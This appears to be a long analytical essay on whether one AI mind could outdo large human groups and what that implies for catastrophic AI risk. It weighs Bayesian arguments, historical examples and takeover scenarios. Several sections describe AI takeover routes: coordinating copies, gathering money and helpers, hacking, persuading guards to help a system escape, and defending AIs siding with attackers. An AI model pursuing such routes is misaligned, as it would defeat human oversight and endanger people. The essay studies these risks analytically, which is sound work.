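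A human may also have solved the problem alone. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His approach is completely different, and Brian Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, considers it credible and without major gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, emphasises that Masullo himself describes the 940-page draft as far from ready, with many problems.

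If Masullo's proof is correct, the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach, and Alpöge and Claude were about a hundred times faster. Masullo would also be another example, like Zhang, of one person working alone who got further than a whole field. If the proof is wrong, the case for better thinking is stronger, though Alpöge and Claude's work would still be that of a person and a model together.

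### Research that no program can check

Outside mathematics, it is often difficult to establish what an AI system contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group had done much of the work, and the discovery can't show that Claude outperformed the group until someone separates what each contributed.

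In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner comparison. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI, each of which had taken its authors months of work. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing, and access to the web. They couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The original authors then reviewed what the agents had written as they would a conference submission.

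The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

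More speed would not have helped much, since the agents finished early and spent less than half the money set aside for the model. More agents might not have helped either, unless some were better at judging which experiments were worth doing. In this case a small human team did what the AI system could not, though the team had months instead of the agents' six days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but OpenAI's proofs that autumn came from a newer model.

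The contrast with mathematics may arise because a verifier such as Lean can check proofs. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both may be right, since much of what people do can't be tested so definitely. Human groups can use Lean too, but an AI system that can make a thousand attempts while they make one benefits far more from it.

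## How much the absence of examples proves

Many people doubt that one individual could achieve something a large group could not, because nobody has ever seen it happen. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes two related arguments. One is that even the highest-performing humans have done nothing impressive enough to suggest that intelligence can achieve much more. The other is that humanity's numbers and diversity could overcome an AI system much smarter than any single person. Grace adds that being a genius brings little extra power today, since geniuses live much as people of average intelligence do.

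By the same argument, we should doubt that a large group of average people can do a genius's work, because nobody has seen one do so, for example by finding Euler's results before he did. Both observations seem broadly true of people, but they support opposite conclusions. How much either one proves depends on how many examples we should have expected to see.

### How many examples to expect

Suppose we start out thinking the claim about individuals is as likely to be true as false. We can picture this as 200 equally likely worlds, with the claim true in 100 of them. In the 100 worlds where it is false, there are no examples. If there would also be no examples in 90% of the worlds where it is true, that adds another 90. We live in one of these 190 worlds without examples, and the claim is true in 90 of them, so our belief in it should fall from 50% to 47%. If only 20% of the worlds where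 the claim is true would have no examples, it is true in 20 of the 120 worlds without examples, and our belief should fall to 17%.

This uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence. If *p* is the probability we first give the claim and *a* is the chance of seeing no examples when the claim is true, the revised probability is *pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance of no examples if the claim is true | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 10% |
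|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 47% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

The value of *a* depends on how many real contests between individuals and groups there have been, and on how likely each was to produce an example. Suppose that, if the claim is true, each contest has a 1% chance of producing one. Ten contests would then produce no examples 90% of the time, and 160 would produce none 20% of the time. Someone who relies on the absence of examples therefore has to show that many contests have taken place, and that the individuals in them were able enough to have a chance.

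The same test applies to the claim that a large group of average people can do a genius's work, which also lacks examples. If we treat the two claims as opposites, and each would have no examples 90% of the time even if true, the two absences cancel out and belief in the claim about individuals returns to 50%. If we would expect to see examples of the claim about groups half the time when it is true, their absence counts for more, and belief in the claim about individuals rises to 64%. But hardly anyone has ever assembled a large group of average people and asked them for a great discovery, so we should expect few examples of groups succeeding whichever claim is true.

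### Fossils that nobody found

Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning when discussing the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) replies to a paper on the slogan by Elliott Sober, whose main example was the search for fossils. If two species share an ancestor, an expedition may find the fossil of an animal intermediate between them. The question is whether failing to find one is evidence against a common ancestor.

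Sober used the law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and favours it more strongly when the ratio between the two probabilities is larger. Suppose an expedition has a 30% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if two species share an ancestor and a 10% chance if they don't. Finding one favours common ancestry by three to one. The chances of finding nothing are 70% and 90%, so finding nothing favours separate ancestry, but only by about 1.3 to one.

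If finding something would count for a hypothesis, not finding it must count at least slightly against it, whatever the exact probabilities. Sober concluded that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally, and can only mean that absence is usually weak evidence. So anyone who would count a clear example of an individual outdoing a large group as evidence for the claim has to accept that the lack of one counts a little against it.

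Strevens proposed another reading, in which absence is evidence but not objective evidence. The chance of finding no fossil of an animal that existed depends on how the animal lived, whether any of its remains turned into fossils and whether they lie where the expedition dug. Scientists disagree about all of these, so they don't agree on the chance. But nobody can find a fossil of an animal that never existed, so everyone has to accept that a find settles the matter, however unlikely they thought the animal's existence was.

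He argued that if we cannot agree on how strongly an empty search counts against the animal's existence, we cannot tell whether it probably never existed or we haven't looked hard enough. He admitted the extreme consequence that no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the search had covered every possible place. He was explaining what statisticians might mean by the slogan rather than defending it, and he thought the view might go a little too far.

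The dispute about individuals and groups has the problem that Strevens describes. One person may think that a true claim would leave no examples 90% of the time, another may think 20%, and they can't tell from the historical record who is right. But they can learn something without an exact figure. If both start out 50% confident in the claim and agree that the chance of finding no examples if it's true is between 20% and 90%, their confidence should fall to somewhere between 17% and 47%. That range is wide but still useful for making a decision.

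The comparison with fossils is also imperfect because an example of an individual outdoing a group is harder to confirm. A fossil proves that the animal existed, but the example depends on what the group could not have done, which nobody can observe directly. If people would often mistake ordinary successes for examples, an apparent example may be weak evidence. For instance, if an apparent example would turn up 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, seeing one should raise our belief in the claim only from 50% to 60%.

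In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that scientists who study the distant past reason from the absence of evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. He thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. It seems sensible to treat the missing examples here the same way. They could be missing for several reasons other than the claim being false, and we can examine each one separately.

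### What a record of humans can show

There may be no examples because humans are too alike. Nobody has ever seen one person lift more than a hundred people can lift together. The strongest people can raise about half a tonne from the ground, and watching another billion people try would probably not have raised that figure much. Yet a crane can easily lift more than a hundred people can. The human record, though excellent evidence of how much a person can lift, was almost no evidence about cranes.

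Something similar may be true of minds. In Miles's bell-curve model, the best of 10 billion people is expected to be 6.4 standard deviations above the average. Suppose an individual had to be 20 standard deviations above the average to outdo any group that people could realistically assemble. The claim could then be true even if no human ever provided an example. In that case *a* is practically 100% for the human record, and the absence of human examples should not change how strongly we believe the claim. The threshold of 20 is made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

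The human record matters much more to a claim about an individual only slightly more able than the best humans. If such an individual could do the work of a hundred thousand people, we might expect the best humans to come close. Grace thinks people who expect this much of one individual are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand, but she grants that one mind might get far ahead in a field where few people work, or where progress depends on the few most capable. So the absence of examples is fair evidence against the claim about a slightly more able individual, but very weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about a mind enormously larger and faster than von Neumann's.

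Sceptics can fairly reply that showing an argument against a claim is weak does not make the claim likely. Suppose someone gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks that if it were true there would still be a 90% chance of finding no examples. After finding none, they should still give the claim only about a 0.9% chance. And if no human case could count against the claim, then by Sober's reasoning no human case can count for it either, so people who dismiss the ordinary human record as irrelevant can't cite Einstein as evidence. They need another kind of support, just as the first people to build a crane had no earlier cranes to go on but could rely on what they knew about ropes and levers.

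DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, accepted that an AI system could quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but doubted that it could solve any that humans would never solve. One commenter replied by asking what a human would observe if there were things that no human could grasp. Perhaps we would observe nothing unusual, since we couldn't recognise such a thing as a problem. But then our failure to notice any would be no evidence that they exist, and no observation could test whether they do.

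This difficulty affects only the claim about what is possible in principle. If an individual can do things that groups cannot do in practice, we would see the individual repeatedly succeed where well-equipped groups had tried and run out of time. DragonGod already grants most of this practical claim in the concession about centuries.

### How examples get lost

If an individual outdoes every available group, the case may leave no usable record, because hardly any historical case includes a group of known size and ability that seriously tried and failed. AI Impacts lists as an open question whether there are any measures on which large organisations can't be arbitrarily better than a single person, and nearly all the experiments in its survey used small groups. The number of real contests may therefore be closer to ten than to 160.

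People also usually stop working on a problem once someone solves it, so we rarely learn how long others would have taken. Calculus is an accidental exception. Newton developed his version in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it for decades, and Leibniz developed his own in the 1670s. If Newton had published at once, we would have no evidence that Leibniz could have found it too, and people might now cite calculus as something only Newton could have done.

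Copying also hides examples. A group that has seen a result can often reproduce it easily, and the result then stops looking like something the group couldn't do. A commenter replying to DragonGod imagined a medieval lord facing someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord has no idea what is going on, although the difference between them is small by the standards of later technology. The commenter conceded that this example has more to do with knowledge than with intelligence. The advantage also wouldn't last, because the lord's craftsmen could make gunpowder once someone showed them the recipe.

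If the question is what people could ever understand, a group that can follow a recipe has shown that the recipe was within its reach. But the ability to copy a recipe afterwards is irrelevant to whether the group could have found it in time. For example, a lord who learns to make gunpowder after losing his castle has learned too late to defend it.

### How examples get made

Apparent examples can also be misleading. In the simplest case, an individual solves a problem that no group had seriously attempted. Many of the open problems that AI systems have recently settled may be of this kind.

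People also remember and repeat some kinds of stories more than others. Suppose groups are the first to solve 950 of a thousand problems and individuals working alone are the first to solve the other 50. If popular histories include half of the individual successes but only one in a hundred of the group ones, readers will learn about 25 individual successes and nine or ten group ones. Individuals will seem to have solved more than 70% of the problems when they actually solved 5%.

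These figures are invented, but we do seem to remember discoverers this way. Connect Savannah, a newspaper in Georgia, notes that few people remember Wallace today, although he and Darwin published a paper together. *Genius Breakthroughs and the Manhattan Project* attributes many breakthroughs to an unpopular, contrarian attitude that it describes as largely unrelated to genius in the usual sense. It adds that such people often succeed only once society has grudgingly accepted their ideas. If that is right, our list of geniuses leaves out equally able people whom nobody listened to and includes some whose main advantage was stubbornness or luck.

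The cases people cite in favour of groups are selected too. Admirers of large projects mention the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings far more often than Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which ran for about ten years from 1982 without achieving its most ambitious aims. So neither side can support its view with a handful of famous cases. It would be much better to choose problems before anyone knows who will solve them, and then count every result, including failures.

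### Whether animals and machines count

If other species count, the claim that nobody has ever seen an example is false, because humans have done things that no number of chimpanzees could. Sceptics who accept this must concede that numbers can't always make up for a difference between minds. They can still argue that no mind could have this kind of advantage over humans, but they need a reason, such as Deutsch's universality, beyond the lack of examples among humans.

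The chimpanzee example also has weaknesses, because humans outdo chimpanzees as a civilisation, which is itself a very large group. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is the only one of its size in the animal kingdom, and a single case is little evidence that another such gap lies above us.

A commenter asked DragonGod which part of the sceptical argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived. DragonGod found the question powerful but was not persuaded. It does show how the absence of examples can mislead, since the chimpanzee would have known of no creature that could outthink any number of chimpanzees, and would have been wrong to conclude that none was coming. But chimpanzees could have drawn the same conclusion in almost any year of the preceding few million and been right about the next year. The absence of examples is a good guide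 as long as the minds in the world stay much the same, but a much worse one when people are building new kinds of mind and improving them every few months.

Narrow AI systems provide many more examples. No team of people without computers could now beat a good chess program, and AlphaGo beat a team of five Go champions. If such cases count, sceptics can no longer say that no individual has ever outdone a group. They can still reasonably claim that none has done so across the wide range of tasks people care about, but that claim is considerably narrower.

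The other side has to concede that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities outside it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes this argument and says we should not treat intelligence as a single quantity. The paper also rejects a common reply from sceptics, who point to AI failures at tasks that look easy. If AI systems have a strange mixture of strengths and weaknesses, even a very capable one will sometimes fail at such tasks, so these failures don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

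The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that games are misleading examples. Computers dominate chess largely because humans think slowly, but most real work, the essay argues, doesn't require high speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a limited tool for the fast part. The essay also denies that an AI system is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help.

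If the group may always use the system it is competing with, though, no system could ever be an example. In chess, as the essay acknowledges, a person with a program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. The pair is at least as good as the program, but the person contributes almost nothing. The comparison also assumes that the system is helping the group. A fairer rule would let the group use every available tool except the system it is competing with.

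### What would change the odds

The essay makes a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. Some persuasion experiments don't test this prediction. For example, a system that raises more money for charity than a professional fundraiser does not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

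The evidence on forecasting is hard to interpret. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a question about events up to 2040. One AI system, which took five minutes and charged $8, gave a probability of 7%, and another gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. We would expect such close agreement if people and machines are both near the limit of what can be predicted, but they may also have relied on the same information and made the same mistakes. We can't distinguish between these explanations using one question about 2040.

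Some observations would make the claim about individuals more likely:

- One copy of an AI system repeatedly solves problems from a list that researchers fixed in advance, while large, well-organised teams with the same deadline and every other available tool fail to solve them.
- Teams of experts examine a system's plans in some field outside games and can never find an improvement. A commenter on the survey by AI Impacts calls this being "instrumentally efficient" relative to the people checking, and thinks nothing yet has this property for humans in general and the real world in general.
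- AI systems clearly and consistently beat trained teams at forecasting elections, contrary to the prediction published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Others would make it less likely:

- A large group of average people who have not seen the published answer finds a result that originally took an exceptional person.
- Teams without access to each new system keep solving as many problems from such a list as the system does, even as the systems improve.
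- AI systems contribute more to technology than the best human geniuses, but none of them contributes more than the whole of society. Grace describes this as how the world might look if her view of individual intelligence is right.

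## How much of the claim the argument for catastrophic risk needs

An AI system could solve problems that no group of people can solve without being able to overpower humanity. In an example from Grace, several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. If people can't make up the difference by working together, society as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI system that can would surpass all of humanity by this measure, but it would be only slightly better than the best mathematicians, and nobody would conclude that it could defeat an army.

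To get from such a system to a catastrophe, an argument has to add several things:

- The system has enough resources. It needs computers to run on, and sooner or later it needs money and some way to act on the physical world, such as laboratories, factories or people who follow its instructions.
- It has enough time. It has to succeed before people notice and shut it down, or reach a position where they no longer can.
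- It can beat opponents who have tools, organisations and AI systems of their own.

The system also needs a reason to try to take over the world. Grace points out that doing so would help a little with almost any goal, but is so expensive and difficult that it would be laughable as a way to pursue nearly any human goal. An AI system would have to find it enormously easier for the attempt to be worthwhile. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether enough intelligence would let a system get everything else it needs.

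### Whether intelligence brings power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain made humans vastly more powerful. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse.

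He also found it implausible that one system could "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". He argued that speed only saves time, because a slower machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a system omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is plenty we can't do, and an AI system would need only a similar advantage over us. A reader with very little connection to MIRI wrote in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* that Davis doesn't significantly misrepresent Bostrom. Either way, the weaker claim is enough for the argument about risk, because a system that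 could defeat humanity would be a catastrophe even if it couldn't stop an asteroid.

The time saved is also what worries MIRI. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people, but were no better in any other way, could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. Davis's slower machine could do the same work, but it would take 250,000 years, which is too long to be of practical use. His point about speed therefore refutes only the claim about what is possible in principle.

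Fast thinkers still have to wait for experiments. Suppose developing a new weapon takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for test results. Thinking a million times faster reduces the nine years to less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. MIRI accepts that this could happen. If a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than the speed of thought, and people could more easily monitor the system.

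MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the present-day knowledge and technology they want. That person might well become extremely rich and powerful. But the traveller arrives with the technology, while an AI system would still have to build any technology it thought of.

Grace looked at the effect of intelligence among people. Someone with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may start with none of them. She knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh an opponent's lead in everything else. Her figures, like the rest of the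 human record, are mainly evidence about systems only slightly cleverer than people.

The distinction between intelligence and power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, and they attribute human power to technology rather than to better brains. They conclude that we should limit what AI systems can do in the world instead of worrying about how intelligent they are. Developers can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Davis had made similar proposals. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and every robot to have an off switch that it couldn't reach. In August 2019 he told Long that he still doubted the risk was large and tractable enough to deserve dedicated work (Long 2019).

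Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence with an internet connection wouldn't need anyone to grant it power, because it could get money and get people to act for it. They compare us to Aztecs who, watching the first Spanish ships arrive, couldn't have guessed what guns would do. They also argue that we can predict the outcome without predicting the method, as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

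The chess comparison is less helpful than it looks because both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began with an extra queen could expect to beat the best program in a slow game. Humanity would start with nearly all the resources, and nobody knows whether an AI system could take enough of them to overcome that advantage. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had better weapons and many thousands of local allies, and smallpox weakened the Aztecs. The example shows how badly people can misjudge an unfamiliar opponent, but it doesn't show that intelligence decided the war.

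### Corporations and governments

Grace also objects that the argument for catastrophic risk proves too much, because nearly all of it still seems to work with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that would be best for everyone. A corporation that pursued only revenue might be useful for a while and then do great harm. Corporations also have abilities far beyond any individual's. By this reasoning, we would expect them to have destroyed humanity or taken control of it, but we treat them as a real problem that other organisations can mostly contain.

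One can answer that corporations are made up of people who restrain them, or that they aren't clever or united enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that the argument about AI then has to mention these differences and show that AI systems lack the same restraints.

Arbital lists many such differences. A corporation can't think faster than its employees, for instance. An AI system might differ in at least four ways:

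- It could think and act faster than any person or company could react.
- It could enlarge a single mind, whose parts exchange information quickly, instead of hiring more people who have to talk to one another.
- It could run copies of itself that all have the same aim and cooperate perfectly.
- It could improve the algorithms it thinks with, whereas a company can't redesign its managers' brains.

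Together these differences could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one project is two months ahead of its closest rival when its AI system begins to think a thousand times faster than people. The system has time for 167 years of thought before the rival catches up.

These are mostly predictions about future systems. Perfect cooperation between copies is especially uncertain, because teams of recent AI agents have often done no better than a single agent with the same budget.

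Arbital also describes what restrains a corporation from inside and outside. The corporation has to deal with other companies, governments and the public, all made up of people as intelligent as its staff. The law can punish its executives personally. Hardly anyone who works there would agree to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. I find this last difference the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on superior intelligence. A company whose employees all wanted the same terrible thing, and would never resign or call the police, would be much more dangerous than any existing company, even if none of them were unusually clever.

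*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. They would never let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal, so companies may be relatively harmless partly because stronger organisations restrain them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The reply concludes that it isn't clear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument for AI risk.

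The historical record suggests that humanity can survive powerful organisations with bad goals as long as others can oppose them. We can infer much less from it about an organisation with no serious rivals, because there has never been one.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept for the sake of argument that AI systems will be far better than people today in many fields. They doubt that these fields would include long-term strategy, which a takeover would require. Nobody can judge a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until someone has carried it out, whereas people can judge a bridge design or a computer program on its own merits as soon as it is finished.

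Their main reason is that complex systems become unpredictable. A sophisticated weather forecast is much better than a simple one for the next few days, but far enough ahead neither does better than the average for the time of year. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when they have grown about a thousandfold, which takes 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add another 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate would add only 40. If politics and business work like this, a planner much more intelligent than other people has only slightly more foresight.

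Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish army test results. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for those who became doctors. Yet the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends less on the ability to process information, which they expect to be AI systems' main advantage.

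This evidence is weak. Companies choose leaders partly for experience, contacts and abilities that the tests didn't measure, and they don't always choose well. High pay could even mean that good judgement at the top is unusually valuable.

Developers may find it hard to train AI systems in long-term planning. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, a hundred-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, but a thousand-step plan succeeds only about 0.004% of the time, so a system that learned only from its successes would have almost nothing to learn from. A bankrupt company also can't go back ten years and try something else, the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position.

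Still, a planner can often do well without predicting much. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so a system can collect them without knowing what will happen. It can also revise its plan as events unfold. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 short, independent contests. That side has a 98% chance of winning most of them, even if it never thinks beyond the next one.

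A commenter on the essay adds that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, whereas Barak and Edelman have to argue that no such strategy exists. Some routes to power can also be short. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to become better than people at hacking, which can give an attacker control of valuable equipment within days.

The essay gives good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees dozens of moves by governments and companies. It gives much less reason to doubt that a system could win through many small advantages. Its case against that possibility relies on another argument, that people will have equally good AI tools for short-term work.

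### Opponents with AI systems of their own

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive directs AI engineers and advisers in one, and an AI system makes all the decisions in the other. If AI systems are brilliant engineers but only modestly better strategists than humans, the second firm has no great advantage. Like Grace, Barak and Edelman favor comparing a future system with people who have the tools of its time.

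Grace describes three advantages that an independent AI system might have over a person with an AI tool. First, a tool with the same ability may not exist. Second, the system can pursue its final goal at every stage of the work, while a tool handles only one part. Third, using one's own abilities is easier than picking up a tool. People who multiply quickly in their heads will use the skill more often in a shop than people who have to find a calculator, but both groups will do the arithmetic when buying a house. Grace therefore expects people with tools to do nearly as well on large, slow decisions, but worse when a situation changes quickly.

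Judging by chess, this balance may not last. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone, but a person now adds almost nothing to a strong program. A commenter replying to Grace argues more generally that if an AI system is better than a person, two AI systems should be better than one paired with a person.

A more serious problem is that people's own AI systems might side against them. If AI attacks become too fast or complicated for people to handle, people will depend on AI systems for defense. Developers would probably have trained the defending systems in much the same way as the attacking ones. If that training often produces the wrong goals, some of the defending systems may have them too and might help the attackers.

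How bad this would be depends on the kind of help people need. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with a proof that attackers can't break into it. A simple program could check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote it. But a system that advises a government during a crisis offers no such proof, and the government may have to act on its advice before anyone can check it.

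Attackers can also target people instead of computers. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems could manipulate people at will, and point out that intelligence is of limited use in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about adults in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

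This result is evidence against the idea that human experts are already nearly as persuasive as anything could be. It doesn't show that AI systems could persuade people to take serious personal risks, such as helping one escape when they could lose their jobs or go to prison for it.

But an AI system may not need to persuade many people. Guarding it is like keeping a secret, a conjunctive task in which every member of the group must succeed. A larger group of guards is therefore weaker, unless the system has to persuade several of them.

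### When the individual is also a group

AI systems can be copied, so the contest may be between two groups rather than between an individual and a group. A person takes about twenty years to educate, but a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned in training. An owner with enough hardware can run thousands of copies at once.

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show how large such a group can already be. Together they produced text about as fast as 120,000 people talking at once. This measures only quantity, but copying could close the hundred-thousand-fold gap that Grace found between one slightly superhuman system and the Manhattan Project.

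Grace allows for this. She objects to the idea of a small number of systems quickly taking over, and says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking all the AI systems do in total. If together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. The outcome also depends on how much of their thinking goes into getting power instead of the work people gave them.

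The speed of growth then matters as much as the intelligence of each system. Suppose AI systems do 0.1% as much thinking as people, and the amount doubles every year. They would do as much thinking as humanity after about ten years, and in that time people could learn from AI systems' failed attempts to seize power. If the amount doubled every three months, people would have only about two and a half years. The number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of computer chips and electricity allows, which depends partly on how quickly factories and power stations are built.

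A group of copies also has weaknesses. Its members are likely to share blind spots, and people who found one could use it against every copy, much as one trick worked against KataGo game after game. The copies might not cooperate as well as Arbital expects. Systems from different developers might have different goals, and some might side with people. If AI systems get better at coordinating only gradually, people should see them act together in increasingly large groups before any group can challenge everyone. People could then limit the systems' access or computing power, if governments and companies agreed to.

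Even people who believe in quality superintelligence use copies of an AI in their arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a takeover by an AI named Sable, which runs as many cooperating copies and gains money and human helpers before it has technology far beyond ours. If the copies win mainly because there are so many of them, the story illustrates the power of a group rather than that of one exceptional mind.

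### What remains if quality superintelligence is impossible

If AI systems could be faster, cheaper and more numerous than people, but could never think in a way that people couldn't, some arguments for catastrophic risk would fail, but most wouldn't.

| Route to catastrophe | Does it survive? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One system uses ideas that people could never understand | No | Quality superintelligence |
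| One system thinks too fast for people to respond | Yes | Plans that don't have to wait long for experiments or construction |
| Many copies with the same aim seize power | Yes | Enough hardware, access and coordination |
| AI systems gradually take over most work and decisions | Yes | Low cost, and people who hand over control or can't keep it |
| A system finds a destructive method almost within human reach | Yes | The means to use it before people have a defence |

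It would still matter in practice if no AI system's plan could rely on ideas beyond human understanding, because people could then understand any plan given enough time and an honest explanation. Barak and Edelman note that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover but that students now learn it at university. Inspecting what AI systems propose would then be a much more promising defence, although it wouldn't help against a plan that a system hid or carried out before anyone had read it.

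The gradual route depends least on intelligence. An AI system no more intelligent than an ordinary employee could replace one if it cost less, and companies that refused to use it might lose business to those that did. Grace's objections to this route are institutional ones, that AI systems may have no legal right to own property, that their earnings may go to their owners, and that people may refuse to put them in positions of authority. She thinks these obstacles would slow AI systems down but might not last if the systems kept becoming more capable. People could also weaken the obstacles, for example by letting AI systems run companies.

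Grace also mentions that minds only slightly better than ours might discover extremely destructive ideas. Nobody has destroyed the world so far, but this is weak evidence against the possibility, because hardly any capable people have tried. If such minds could do this, a system could be dangerous without being able to outthink a large group in general. It would need only one idea that worked, while the people defending against it might have to think of every such idea first.

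Proving that quality superintelligence is possible would also not be enough to show that it could take over. A system far more intelligent than any person could run on one isolated computer and be used only to prove theorems, with a simple program checking the proofs. It might solve problems that no group of people could solve and still have no way to act on anything else. Its danger would increase as people connected it to the internet, trusted its advice and gave it control of equipment, even if it never became more intelligent.
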